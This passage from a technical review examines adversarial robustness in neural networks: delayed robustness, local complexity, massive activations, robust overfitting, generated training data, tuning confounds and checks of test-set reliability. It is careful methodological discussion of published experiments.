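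The main example is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under attack began to rise after about 10,000 training steps and was close to its test accuracy by 200,000. Accuracy under attack rose similarly in a small fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps, in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and in a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A 12-layer language model trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare's text also became more robust to attacks that altered the vectors representing the text inside the model, rather than the text itself.

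The attack was PGD under the ℓ∞ norm, with six budgets from 0.03 to 0.20 and a step size of 0.0156. It took 100 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other datasets. Ten steps can move a pixel by at most 0.156, so an attack that starts from the original image can't reach the two largest budgets, 0.16 and 0.20.

The CIFAR-10 result is surprisingly strong. Even the smallest budget is about 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an ordinary network appears to lose very little accuracy at that budget. The most robust of the 98 adversarially trained models in Bunzel's comparison loses 18 points at the same budget.

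### Local complexity

Humayun and colleagues attribute delayed robustness to a change in the network's geometry. Most of their networks use ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output the larger of that sum and zero. Each neuron has a switching surface, the set of inputs for which its sum is zero. These surfaces divide the space of possible images into regions, and within each region the whole network is a linear function plus a constant.

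Local complexity estimates how many switching surfaces pass close to a given image:

1. Choose 25 random directions at right angles to one another. Move a small distance, usually 0.005, forwards and backwards along each, which gives 50 points around the image.
2. Compute every first-layer neuron's weighted sum at all 50 points. If the sum is positive at some points and negative at others, the neuron's switching surface passes between them, so count that neuron.
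3. Feed the first layer's outputs for the 50 points into the second layer, count again, and continue through the network.
4. Add up the counts for all layers, then average over about 1,000 images.

The calculation uses neither the labels nor the loss. On a small MNIST network, its result changed during training in much the same way as an exact count of the regions.

Local complexity typically fell at the start of training, rose until the network had fitted its training data, and then fell again. During the second fall, the regions around training and test images grew larger while switching surfaces gathered near the decision boundary. Humayun and colleagues called this change "region migration". Late in the training of one MNIST network, they counted the regions in four equal areas of a two-dimensional slice through the input space. The two areas near the decision boundary contained 123,156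 and 88,362 regions, and the two farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018.

The second fall always began before delayed robustness appeared, though Humayun and colleagues don't know why it starts so late. It began earlier in wider networks and with more training data, and later with a larger amount of randomly labelled data, which takes longer to memorise.

A classifier can have low local complexity without being robust. A linear classifier has no switching surfaces, so its local complexity is zero everywhere, but tilting its boundary can remove nearly all its robustness. The measure also covers only a tiny neighbourhood, using 50 points at an ℓ2 distance of 0.005 from the image. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 moves it by about 1.7, more than 300 times as far.

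The timing also does not establish a cause, because many quantities change late in training. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) illustrate this in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* with a deliberately absurd example, in which the number of primes among a network's rounded parameters tracks its test accuracy during grokking.

A later explanation concerns slope as well as the number of regions. For a linear function w·x, the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x| / |w|, which is greatest when w points in the same direction as x. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *GrokAlign*, prove a version of this for a single region of a network and argue that delayed robustness requires this alignment. They also observe that ordinary training does not keep the slopes bounded, so they penalize steep slopes to produce the alignment. However, when they used alignment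 to track delayed robustness on synthetic data, they tested the network with random noise, which is much easier to resist than an attack.

Batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, largely removes delayed robustness. It shifts and rescales each neuron's weighted sums using their mean and standard deviation over a batch of images. This tends to keep the switching surfaces close to the data, which would prevent region migration. When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation to their CIFAR-10 networks, delayed robustness disappeared or came much later. Their results give little reason to expect it in a standard ResNet-18, which includes batch normalisation.

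### Testing the effect with AutoAttack

Gradient masking could produce much the same curve. Humayun and colleagues kept training their CIFAR-10 networks long after the networks had fitted the data, and they used no weight decay. Under those conditions, logits can keep growing until softmax collapse weakens PGD.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a real effect. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) studies the margin by which the correct class's score exceeds the others, adjusted for the size of the weights. For a broad class of networks, Lyu and Li proved that a smoothed version of this margin keeps growing once the training loss is low enough. Larger weights alone cannot cause that growth, and they suggested that longer training might therefore improve robustness. Their margin is not the distance to the decision boundary, though,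 so testing whether robustness improves still requires attacks.

Humayun and colleagues ran AutoAttack in one setting and again found that robustness rose. But test accuracy was rising at the same time, which by itself would raise robust accuracy.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. They used AutoAttack on a fully connected network trained on MNIST, a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, two vision transformers and a small language model, and found that accuracy under attack rose late in training. AutoAttack's DLR loss does not depend on the scale of the logits, and Square Attack, which they used only on images, needs no gradients. Vanishing gradients are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise. They also trained the MNIST network with a squared-error loss, which pulls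 outputs towards fixed values and so does not favour ever-larger logits.

However, Fahradyan and colleagues used much smaller budgets. On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette the budget was 0.0025, less than one step on the 0-to-255 colour scale and a twelfth of the smallest budget in the 2024 study. They also ran AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks for 10 steps with five restarts, compared with 100 steps in Croce and Hein's standard version, and Square Attack for 2,000 queries instead of 5,000. Their results make it likely that robustness to tiny perturbations rises late in training, but do not support the much larger claim that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network eventually resists perturbations of 8/255.

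Fahradyan and colleagues extended the test to the Pythia language models, which have public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They attacked the vectors representing the input text, with a budget of 0.001 for the model with 160 million parameters. As local complexity fell, accuracy under attack rose in both this model and one with 1.4 billion parameters. The rise came relatively early in training, soon after ordinary accuracy had levelled off. They suggest it came earlier because the training set was much larger. A rise this early is weak evidence that robustness and accuracy move separately.

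### Zeroing the largest activations

Fahradyan and colleagues trace region migration to massive activations, a few values inside a network that grow far larger than the rest. A point's distance from a neuron's switching surface is |w·x + b| / |w|, where x is here the neuron's input, w its weights and b a constant. If one coordinate of x is very large and the neuron gives it enough weight, the point lies far from the surface. They prove that, under assumptions about the weights of a simple network, a large enough activation keeps a point away from every switching surface in that network. The proof does not cover attention or normalisation layers, which transformers depend on.

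To test the link, the researchers set the largest activations in trained networks to zero. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of activations chosen at random. Zeroing the largest activations lowered clean accuracy so much that accuracy under attack became hard to interpret. They therefore switched to measuring consistency, their term for perturbation stability.

| Network | Activations zeroed | Clean accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
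|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny (images) | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| ViT Tiny (images) | Top four | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| ViT Tiny (images) | Random four | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT (Shakespeare) | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| GPT (Shakespeare) | Top four | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| GPT (Shakespeare) | Random four | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |

Zeroing the top four activations in ViT Tiny, a small vision transformer, cut consistency by 18 points, compared with about one point for random activations. All the figures for the intact network and the top-four test are whole multiples of 1/128, so the researchers probably used 128 images. Even with so few images, an unpaired 95% interval for the 18-point drop is about 7 to 29 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

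The cause of the drop is less clear, because clean accuracy also fell by 12.5 points. Consistency avoids counting those lost correct answers as lost robustness, but it doesn't show whether the remaining correct answers became easier to attack. In the intact ViT Tiny, between 11.7% and 39.8% of images could be both correct and stable, depending on how many of the stable predictions were wrong. Its conditional robustness is therefore between 16% and 55%. With the top four activations zeroed, the range is 0% to 37%. These ranges overlap, so conditional robustness may not have fallen.

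The same calculation shows that GPT's conditional robustness fell, from at least 36% to at most 8%. But this network also lost more than half its clean accuracy, and a badly damaged network may be easier to fool because its remaining correct answers have smaller margins. Zeroing random activations doesn't test this explanation, because it hardly damaged the network. A better control would lower clean accuracy by the same amount another way, such as by adding noise to the weights, and then compare consistency.

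In the experiment, removing massive activations raised local complexity in every network tested, which supports the claim that these activations keep it low. It is still an open question whether low local complexity makes a network robust.

### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, long runs usually have the opposite effect. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust test accuracy peaks partway through training and then declines, while robust training accuracy keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting. The table compares the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy to the average of the last five epochs, using 10-step ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

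| Dataset and training method | Clean, best | Clean, final | Robust, best | Robust, final | Conditional robustness, best to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, standard | 89.8% | 90.0% | 61.0% | 54.4% | 68% to 60% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 86.1% | 86.6% | 56.8% | 48.6% | 66% to 56% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.1% | 85.0% | 55.0% | 49.4% | 65% to 58% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 52.7% | 54.1% | 28.1% | 21.4% | 53% to 40% |

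In all four cases, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell by 5.6 to 8.2 points. Gradient masking at the later checkpoint would raise measured robust accuracy, and images that the networks newly classified correctly but still misclassified under attack would leave it unchanged, so neither explains the fall. The networks must have lost robustness on images they had previously classified correctly under attack, as Wu and colleagues' networks did late in training.

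*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) followed the test images that a network classified robustly at its best checkpoint but not at its last. At the last checkpoint, the network often still classified these images correctly without an attack. The paper suggests that the network keeps the features it needs to recognise them but also memorises noise in the training set, which an attacker can then exploit.

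The best checkpoint's robust accuracy in the table is slightly inflated because Rice and colleagues used the test set to choose that checkpoint. When they instead chose a ResNet-18 checkpoint using 1,000 images held out of training, its robust accuracy on the test set was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint.

The learning rate affects when the decline begins. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy jumped just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then started to fall. Smoother schedules removed the jump but not the decline. On SVHN, where training started at a lower learning rate, the decline began before any cut. Wider networks generally reached higher robust accuracy, but they also lost much of it with long training.

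Robust overfitting also distorts comparisons between training methods. Rice and colleagues measured 57.7% robust accuracy under PGD with 20 steps for standard adversarial training at its best checkpoint. The published figure for TRADES on the same architecture, also from an early checkpoint, was 56.6%. Comparing that figure with the final checkpoint of standard training would have shown a gain for TRADES that came from stopping early.

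Changing the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, does not prevent the decline. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that the Muon optimiser reached high robust accuracy much sooner than two common alternatives, but several runs still showed robust overfitting. It recommends choosing the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on a validation set, rather than the one with the highest clean accuracy or the one from the last epoch.

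None of this directly contradicts delayed robustness. Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs lasted about 78,000 steps, well within the period when Humayun and colleagues' ResNet-18 seemed to become more robust. But the two studies used different training examples, optimisers and regularisation, and only Humayun and colleagues removed batch normalisation. Together, the results suggest that the effect of longer training depends heavily on how the network is trained.

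### Adding generated images

Robust overfitting nearly disappears when the training set is large enough. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added images from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise and had been trained only on CIFAR-10. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs on different numbers of generated images. The table gives each network's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, both at the checkpoint that did best against PGD on a validation set and at the last checkpoint.

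| Generated images available | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The network lost 9 points between its best and last checkpoints when trained without generated images, and none when trained with a million. Every epoch used 50,000 images in total, so the extra images replaced repeated ones instead of adding updates. Additional updates were a confound in Stutz and colleagues' experiment. With 50 million generated images available, a network would seldom see the same one twice in 400 epochs, so it had little opportunity to memorise them. As the number of images grew, accuracy on the training data fell while test accuracy rose.

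With 20 million generated images and a larger batch size, longer training also helped. Going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final clean accuracy from 91.45% to 92.54% and AutoAttack accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Under the split used earlier, about 0.8 points of the 3.5-point AutoAttack gain come from clean accuracy and 2.7 from conditional robustness. These figures come from separate runs, but five repeats of a similar recipe had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points under AutoAttack. Scaling up the data may help less if the synthetic images are poor, as Zimmerli and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

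*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) builds on this recipe by using a diffusion model's internal representations as an extra training signal. On CIFAR-10, with the same architecture, clean accuracy rose from 92.44% to 93.17% and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 67.31% to 67.86%, while conditional robustness stayed at 72.8%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 1.5 points and robust accuracy by 0.55 points, while conditional robustness fell from 52.3% to 51.9%. On both datasets, the higher clean accuracy is enough to account for the robust gains.

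### Comparing checkpoints at the same clean cost

One training method may lose clean accuracy early in training and another late. Comparing their final or most robust checkpoints then mixes differences in robustness with differences in clean accuracy. Researchers can instead decide in advance how much clean accuracy a method may lose, then compare the most robust checkpoint within that limit from each run.

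*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) applies this approach to systems that identify where a photograph was taken by retrieving a similar one from a database. The method also applies to the classifiers above, but the numbers don't, because these systems retrieve images rather than classify them. The measure of success is the share of photographs for which the top result shows the right place.

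They started from two pretrained models, SuperVLAD and BoQ, and compared plain adversarial training with a version that adds an anchor. The anchor penalises the model if its output for an attacked photograph moves away from the original model's output for the clean one. Every three epochs, they measured clean success and success under PGD on validation photographs, then plotted every checkpoint. Before the experiments, they decided to allow a loss of at most five points of clean success. The table gives the best average success under attacks at 2/255 and 4/255 for three such limits.

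| Clean loss allowed | SuperVLAD, plain | SuperVLAD, anchored | BoQ, plain | BoQ, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0% | 47.3% | 0% | 55.3% |
| 10 points | 21.7% | 47.3% | 28.7% | 55.3% |
| No limit | 56.1% | 47.3% | 58.3% | 55.3% |

Plain training had no checkpoint within the five-point limit, so its entry at that limit is the original model, which has no robustness. Plain training overtook the anchored method only after losing 14.3 points of clean success on SuperVLAD and 13.0 on BoQ. Which method wins therefore depends on the limit, and a researcher who set it after seeing the curves could make either method win. Plotting every checkpoint lets readers apply their own limit.

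The comparison still needs separate test data and a strong attack. Kira and colleagues compared the methods' most robust checkpoints on four test sets, using McNemar's test on the same attacked photographs. At 4/255, plain training was significantly more robust on every set. At 2/255, the methods were about equally robust on average, although clean success was about ten points higher for the anchored models. Kira and colleagues got the same result on SuperVLAD when they ran the attack for five times as many steps, but they did not try a gradient-free attack.

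The clean limit did not hold on new data either. The anchored SuperVLAD model lost 4.6 points of clean success on the validation photographs, 1.6 on one test set and 21.1 on another, whose photographs differed much more from the training data. To measure how much of the loss came from further training alone, the researchers trained a copy of SuperVLAD on the same data without attacks. The copy lost 6.5 points on the test set with the greatest seasonal changes, compared with 17 for the anchored model.

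## When a robustness gain looks like better generalisation

If a new training method raises both clean and robust accuracy on a test set, its developers could claim that the model resists perturbations better, that it is more accurate on new, unaltered images, or that its test scores reliably estimate how well it will do on such images. People can call any of these better generalisation, but each claim needs its own evidence.

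| Claim | Evidence needed | What can imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| The model resists perturbations better | Higher conditional robustness on images that both models classify correctly, under an attack that works well on both | Higher clean accuracy; gradient masking |
| The model is more accurate on new data | Higher clean accuracy, over several training runs, on images that played no part in training or tuning | A lucky run; tuning on the test images |
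| The test score is an honest estimate | Fresh images from the same source, or a statistical test of whether the model depends on the test images | A statistical test too weak to find the dependence |

Choosing the best of many networks by their test scores can inflate both clean and robust accuracy, just as picking the best checkpoint can. A stronger attack on the same images would not reveal this inflation.

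### How robust training can raise clean accuracy

Ordinary data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of the training images, such as crops and flips, usually to raise clean accuracy. Adversarial examples are altered copies too, so training on them can also raise clean accuracy, regardless of its effect on robustness.

Tsipras and colleagues tested this by training networks on different numbers of images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. With few training images, networks trained against ℓ2 attacks had higher clean accuracy than ordinary ones, especially on MNIST. The advantage shrank as the training set grew and eventually became a disadvantage. They argue that a network trained on few images doesn't learn to ignore small changes that any good classifier should ignore, and that adversarial examples help it do so. They also checked whether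 the loss of clean accuracy on full datasets came from leaving clean images out of training. Mixing clean images into every batch raised clean accuracy slightly but usually lowered robust accuracy by a roughly proportional amount.

If clean and robust accuracy rise together on a thousand images, the gain may therefore be an effect of augmentation, and it may reverse on the full dataset.

Yang and colleagues instead used regularisation, adding dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, to several training methods. The table gives their results under 10-step PGD with a budget of about 8/255. The version of robust self-training shown combines a clean loss and a robust loss. Conditional robustness is calculated from the other two figures.

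| Dataset and training | Clean, without and with dropout | Under PGD, without and with | Conditional robustness, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary | 95.85%, 96.66% | 2.66%, 1.52% | 3%, 2% |
| SVHN, standard adversarial | 91.68%, 93.05% | 54.17%, 57.90% | 59%, 62% |
| SVHN, robust self-training | 92.39%, 95.19% | 51.39%, 55.22% | 56%, 58% |
| SVHN, TRADES (λ = 6) | 91.83%, 93.46% | 58.12%, 63.24% | 63%, 68% |
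| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.81%, 93.87% | 0.00%, 0.00% | 0%, 0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial | 83.51%, 85.20% | 43.51%, 43.07% | 52%, 51% |
| CIFAR-10, robust self-training | 83.87%, 85.49% | 41.75%, 40.24% | 50%, 47% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (λ = 6) | 84.46%, 84.69% | 48.58%, 52.32% | 58%, 62% |

On SVHN, dropout raised both clean and robust accuracy for all three robust methods. On CIFAR-10, it raised both only for TRADES. The other two methods gained clean accuracy and lost a little robust accuracy, though the 0.44-point loss for standard adversarial training is small enough to be noise.

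The rows for ordinary training serve as a control and show that dropout alone provides no robustness. With TRADES, most of the gain in robust accuracy comes from conditional robustness rather than higher clean accuracy. Robust accuracy (R) is clean accuracy (A) multiplied by conditional robustness (C), or R = A × C. On SVHN, robust accuracy rose by 5.1 points, with about 4.0 from conditional robustness and 1.1 from clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, almost all of the 3.7-point gain comes from conditional robustness.

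Dropout seems to have helped by making the network fit the training images less closely. For TRADES on SVHN, it lowered accuracy on clean training images from 97.2% to 93.9% and on attacked training images from 82.0% to 69.2%, while accuracy rose on both clean and attacked test images. The comparison does not include early stopping, which also limits how closely a network fits attacked training images and so might have produced some of the same gain.

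Simpler regularisers can also have large effects. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, argued that weight decay, which penalises large weights, is the better choice. They wrote that it works across a wider range of conditions, while adversarial training tends to worsen a model's other vulnerabilities. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, adjusted the strength of weight decay at every training step. This raised robustness by 10% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100 compared with the best fixed setting. These gains are relative, so a 10% gain on a robust accuracy of 50% would be five points.

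Extra data is easier to spot but just as hard to separate from the method that uses it. Robust self-training, for example, was designed to use unlabelled images, but Yang and colleagues removed them so that every method in their comparison had the same data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *OODRobustBench*, a large benchmark of robust models on shifted data, that extra data, data augmentation, newer architectures and some kinds of regularisation could all improve robustness. When a method combines several of these, each needs a separate test.

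### Tuning

Training settings that papers barely mention can matter as much as the method. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings behind 21 published CIFAR-10 defences. These were trained for 30 to 300 epochs, with batches of 32 to 256 images and weight decay between 0.0001 and 0.0005. In the paper's own experiments, a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points.

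They then changed one setting at a time in standard adversarial training. The table gives some of their results for a ResNet-18 at 8/255.

| Change | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Batch normalisation uses stored averages during the training attack | 83.48% | 53.64% | 48.75% |
| Label smoothing of 0.3 | 82.51% | 54.34% | 49.24% |
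| Adam optimiser | 83.20% | 48.87% | 44.04% |
| Training attack stops early | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |

The batch normalisation setting determines whether the network uses statistics from the current batch or stored averages while generating adversarial examples. Switching to stored averages raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points in six architectures and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points. Two research teams that chose different settings could therefore report different clean accuracies for the same defence.

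Stopping the training attack early raises clean accuracy by four points. Robust accuracy falls by only 0.4 points when measured with PGD, but by 2.5 points when measured with AutoAttack.

Tuning on clean accuracy alone can also hide a loss of robustness. In a wider network, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 changed clean accuracy by only 0.2 points but cut accuracy under PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size brought PGD accuracy back up to 55.49%.

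### Control runs

Each of these routes calls for a different control.

| Possible source of the clean gain | Control run | Result that would implicate it |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Ordinary training with random perturbations of the same size | The control gains as much clean accuracy |
| Regularisation | Ordinary training with well-tuned weight decay, dropout and early stopping | The control gains as much clean accuracy |
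| Extra data | Ordinary training with the extra images, and the robust method without them | The gain appears only with the extra images |
| Tuning | The same number of settings tried for every method, chosen on the same validation images | The new method's lead shrinks or disappears |
| Longer training | The baseline trained for as many weight updates | The baseline catches up |

To explain a gain in robust accuracy, researchers need the same controls with standard adversarial training in place of ordinary training.

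The most informative design trains both the new method and the baseline with and without each possible confound, as Yang and colleagues did with dropout. On SVHN, TRADES lowers clean accuracy by 4.0 points when neither network uses dropout, and by 3.2 points when both do. If only the TRADES network used dropout, the drop would appear to be 2.4 points, because the ordinarily trained network would miss the accuracy that it also gains from dropout.

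### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

Adversarial training can also make a network harder to fool and still lower its robust accuracy, if the network makes enough additional ordinary errors. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, analyse this with the inequality

robust error ≤ clean error + susceptibility

Susceptibility is the share of inputs whose prediction an attack can change, or one minus perturbation stability.

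They prove that the problem can arise in linear classification with few training examples. In one of their settings, each input has 1,000 coordinates. The first is +3 for one class and −3 for the other, and the remaining 999 are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker can move the first coordinate by up to 2.5, which never changes the true class. Training against this attack has the same effect as moving every training example 2.5 closer to the boundary, so that the useful coordinate is only ±0.5. With just 50 examples, the noise coordinates can separate the two classes by chance, and the classifier shifts its weight onto them. Their formulas give approximately these results:

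| Training | Clean error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 37% | 37% |
| Adversarial, budget 2.5 | 37% | 21% | 48% |

The second classifier's robust accuracy is 11 points lower than the first's, but its conditional robustness is higher, at over 80% compared with about 65%. A paper that reported only conditional robustness would present the second classifier as an improvement.

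Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs. They pasted pictures of birds onto random backgrounds and trained a ResNet-50, already pretrained on ImageNet, to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The attack made the bird darker or brighter without changing the background. With only 20 training images, adversarial training raised clean error more than it lowered susceptibility, which fell only slightly. Early stopping narrowed the gap in robust error between the two training methods, but robust error still averaged 33.5% after adversarial training, compared with 29.1% after standard training. They give no standard errors for these averages, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

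Adversarial training helped with more than about 200 images. The result also applies only to what the paper calls directed attacks, which use their budget to remove information about the class. The attacks tested included changes in lighting, motion blur on the birds, and small black squares placed over CIFAR-10 images.

This may explain why scarce data had the opposite effect in Tsipras and colleagues' experiments. A small ℓ2 perturbation of a handwritten digit mostly changes things that a good classifier should ignore, so training on perturbed digits is useful augmentation. Darkening the bird in an image hides some of what the network needs to learn, and 20 images are too few to make up for the loss.

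### Using adversarial examples to check a test score

None of these controls can show whether years of tuning on the same test images have inflated a model's score. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) proposes a way to detect this without collecting new images. The method estimates the model's ordinary error in two ways from the same test set and checks whether the estimates agree.

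One estimate is the usual test error. For the other, an attack g alters each correctly classified image so that the model gets it wrong, if it can, and leaves images that are already misclassified alone. This makes errors far too common, so each error receives a weight that corrects for the change. With m test images, the adversarial estimate is

(1/m) × Σ e(g(xᵢ)) × h(g(xᵢ))

where e is 1 if the model misclassifies an image and 0 otherwise, and h is the weight. For the attack they use on photographs, h(x) = 1/(1 + n(x)), where n(x) is the number of other images that the attack would turn into x.

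Suppose that there are only four images, all equally likely, and that the model misclassifies one of them, so its true error is 25%. The attack turns one of the other three into the misclassified image. In a large sample, half of the images are then errors. Each error has a weight of 1/2, because two equally likely originals now produce the same misclassified image, so the adversarial estimate is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. Now suppose that the test set contains only the three images that the model gets right, as it might if someone had chosen the model for its score on them. The test error is zero, but the attack still turns one of the three images into an error, so the adversarial estimate is 1/3 × 1/2, or about 17%. The difference between the two estimates of error on this test set suggests that the model and the test set are not independent.

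The method compares the estimates image by image, much as McNemar's test compares two models. For each image it computes

Tᵢ = e(g(xᵢ)) × h(g(xᵢ)) − e(xᵢ)

If the model is independent of the test set, T averages zero apart from chance. Werpachowski and colleagues reject independence with a p-value of δ if the size of the average exceeds

√(2σ² ln(3/δ) / m) + 3U ln(3/δ) / m

where σ² is the variance of the Tᵢ and U is the width of their possible range, which is 1.5 for this attack.

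The calculation assumes that every image has one correct label, that the attack never changes that label, and that the attack leaves misclassified images unchanged. It also assumes that an altered image is as likely to occur as the original. This rules out most familiar attacks, because a photograph with an adversarial pattern added to its pixels is less likely than the photograph itself. Werpachowski and colleagues instead shift the image by up to five pixels in each direction, which is reasonable for ImageNet because its photographs are not carefully centred. They exclude MNIST and CIFAR-10 because those images are carefully centred, so the method does not cover the datasets that most robustness studies use.

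As a check, they applied the test to VGG16 and its own ImageNet training set, where the dependence is certain. With all 1.27 million training images, the test rejected independence with 99.9994% confidence. Neither comparing separate confidence intervals for the two estimates nor using weaker versions of the attack detected the dependence. On the test set, the p-value was 0.96. For ResNet-50, averaging over 120 training runs gave a p-value of 1.

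These high p-values are not strong evidence that the test scores are unbiased. The threshold is deliberately conservative, so p-values near 1 are normal whenever the test finds nothing. More importantly, the method failed to detect the dependence on the training set when it was given only about as many training images as the test set contains. Werpachowski and colleagues acknowledge that the test may have been too weak.

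The result also does not measure robustness. The test uses adversarial examples only to estimate ordinary error, and the weights cancel the effect of the attack's success. The test works worse on robust models. If no shift could fool a model, the attack would leave every image unchanged, every Tᵢ would be zero, and the test could never detect dependence. A higher p-value for a more robust model is therefore not evidence that its test score is more reliable.

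### Collecting new test images

A more direct check is to test existing models on new images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower than on the original test set for CIFAR-10, and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

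A drop in accuracy between the original test set and a new one has three parts. The adaptivity gap comes from tuning on the original test images, the distribution gap comes from systematic differences between the old and new images, and the rest comes from chance in drawing the new sample. Chance is too small to explain the observed drops, but we can't separate the other two parts using a single model's accuracy.

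The trend across many models is more informative. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, newer models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. They gained more. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the new images was close to

1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

so each extra point on the original test set came with about 1.7 points on the new one. On ImageNet the slope was 1.11. The models' rankings also hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images are slightly harder, though they could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new images by the same amount.

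Small choices in selecting images had large effects. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of photographs, selecting images by the share of paid annotators who agreed that an image belonged to its class.

| Selection rule | Average agreement | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
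| Highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces most of the 11.7-point drop it examines on the matched set to noise in measured annotator agreement. Only about ten annotators had judged each image. The pool of new photographs contained many poor examples, so high measured agreement was more likely to be due to luck for a new image than for an original one. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 annotators judge each image, average agreement was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained.

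Recht and colleagues also tested the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Its accuracy on the new images fell almost exactly on the line for the other models, so its resistance to ℓ∞ attacks brought no extra accuracy on slightly different photographs. Because the line is steep, the loss of clean accuracy from robust training looks larger on the new images. For two networks with 96% and 87% accuracy on the original test set, the line predicts about 90% and 74% on the new one, so the gap grows from 9 points to about 15.

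The same check works for other unusual claims. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) reports that networks trained on adversarial examples whose labels look wrong to people can classify normal photographs. To guard against overfitting to the usual test set, the paper also reports results for two of these networks on the new CIFAR-10 images. They scored 44% and 55%, well above the 10% expected from guessing.

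Robust accuracy needs this check too, since developers can tune a defence on attacked test images just as they can on clean ones. Croce and colleagues attacked robust CIFAR-10 models on several other test sets, including the new images from Recht and colleagues, and found that robust accuracy on these sets correlated strongly with robust accuracy on the original. Li and colleagues found a similar link under many kinds of shift in a study of 706 robust models, although robustness often fell sharply. A stable ranking is evidence that the gains of newer defences don't come mainly from tuning on the original test images, but the original scores can still overstate robustness on new images.

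The new CIFAR-10 set is also small. If two models disagree on 2.7% of clean images, as in the earlier hypothetical example, its 2,000 images are enough to detect a difference of about one percentage point 80% of the time. Detecting a smaller gain in clean accuracy equally reliably would take more new images.
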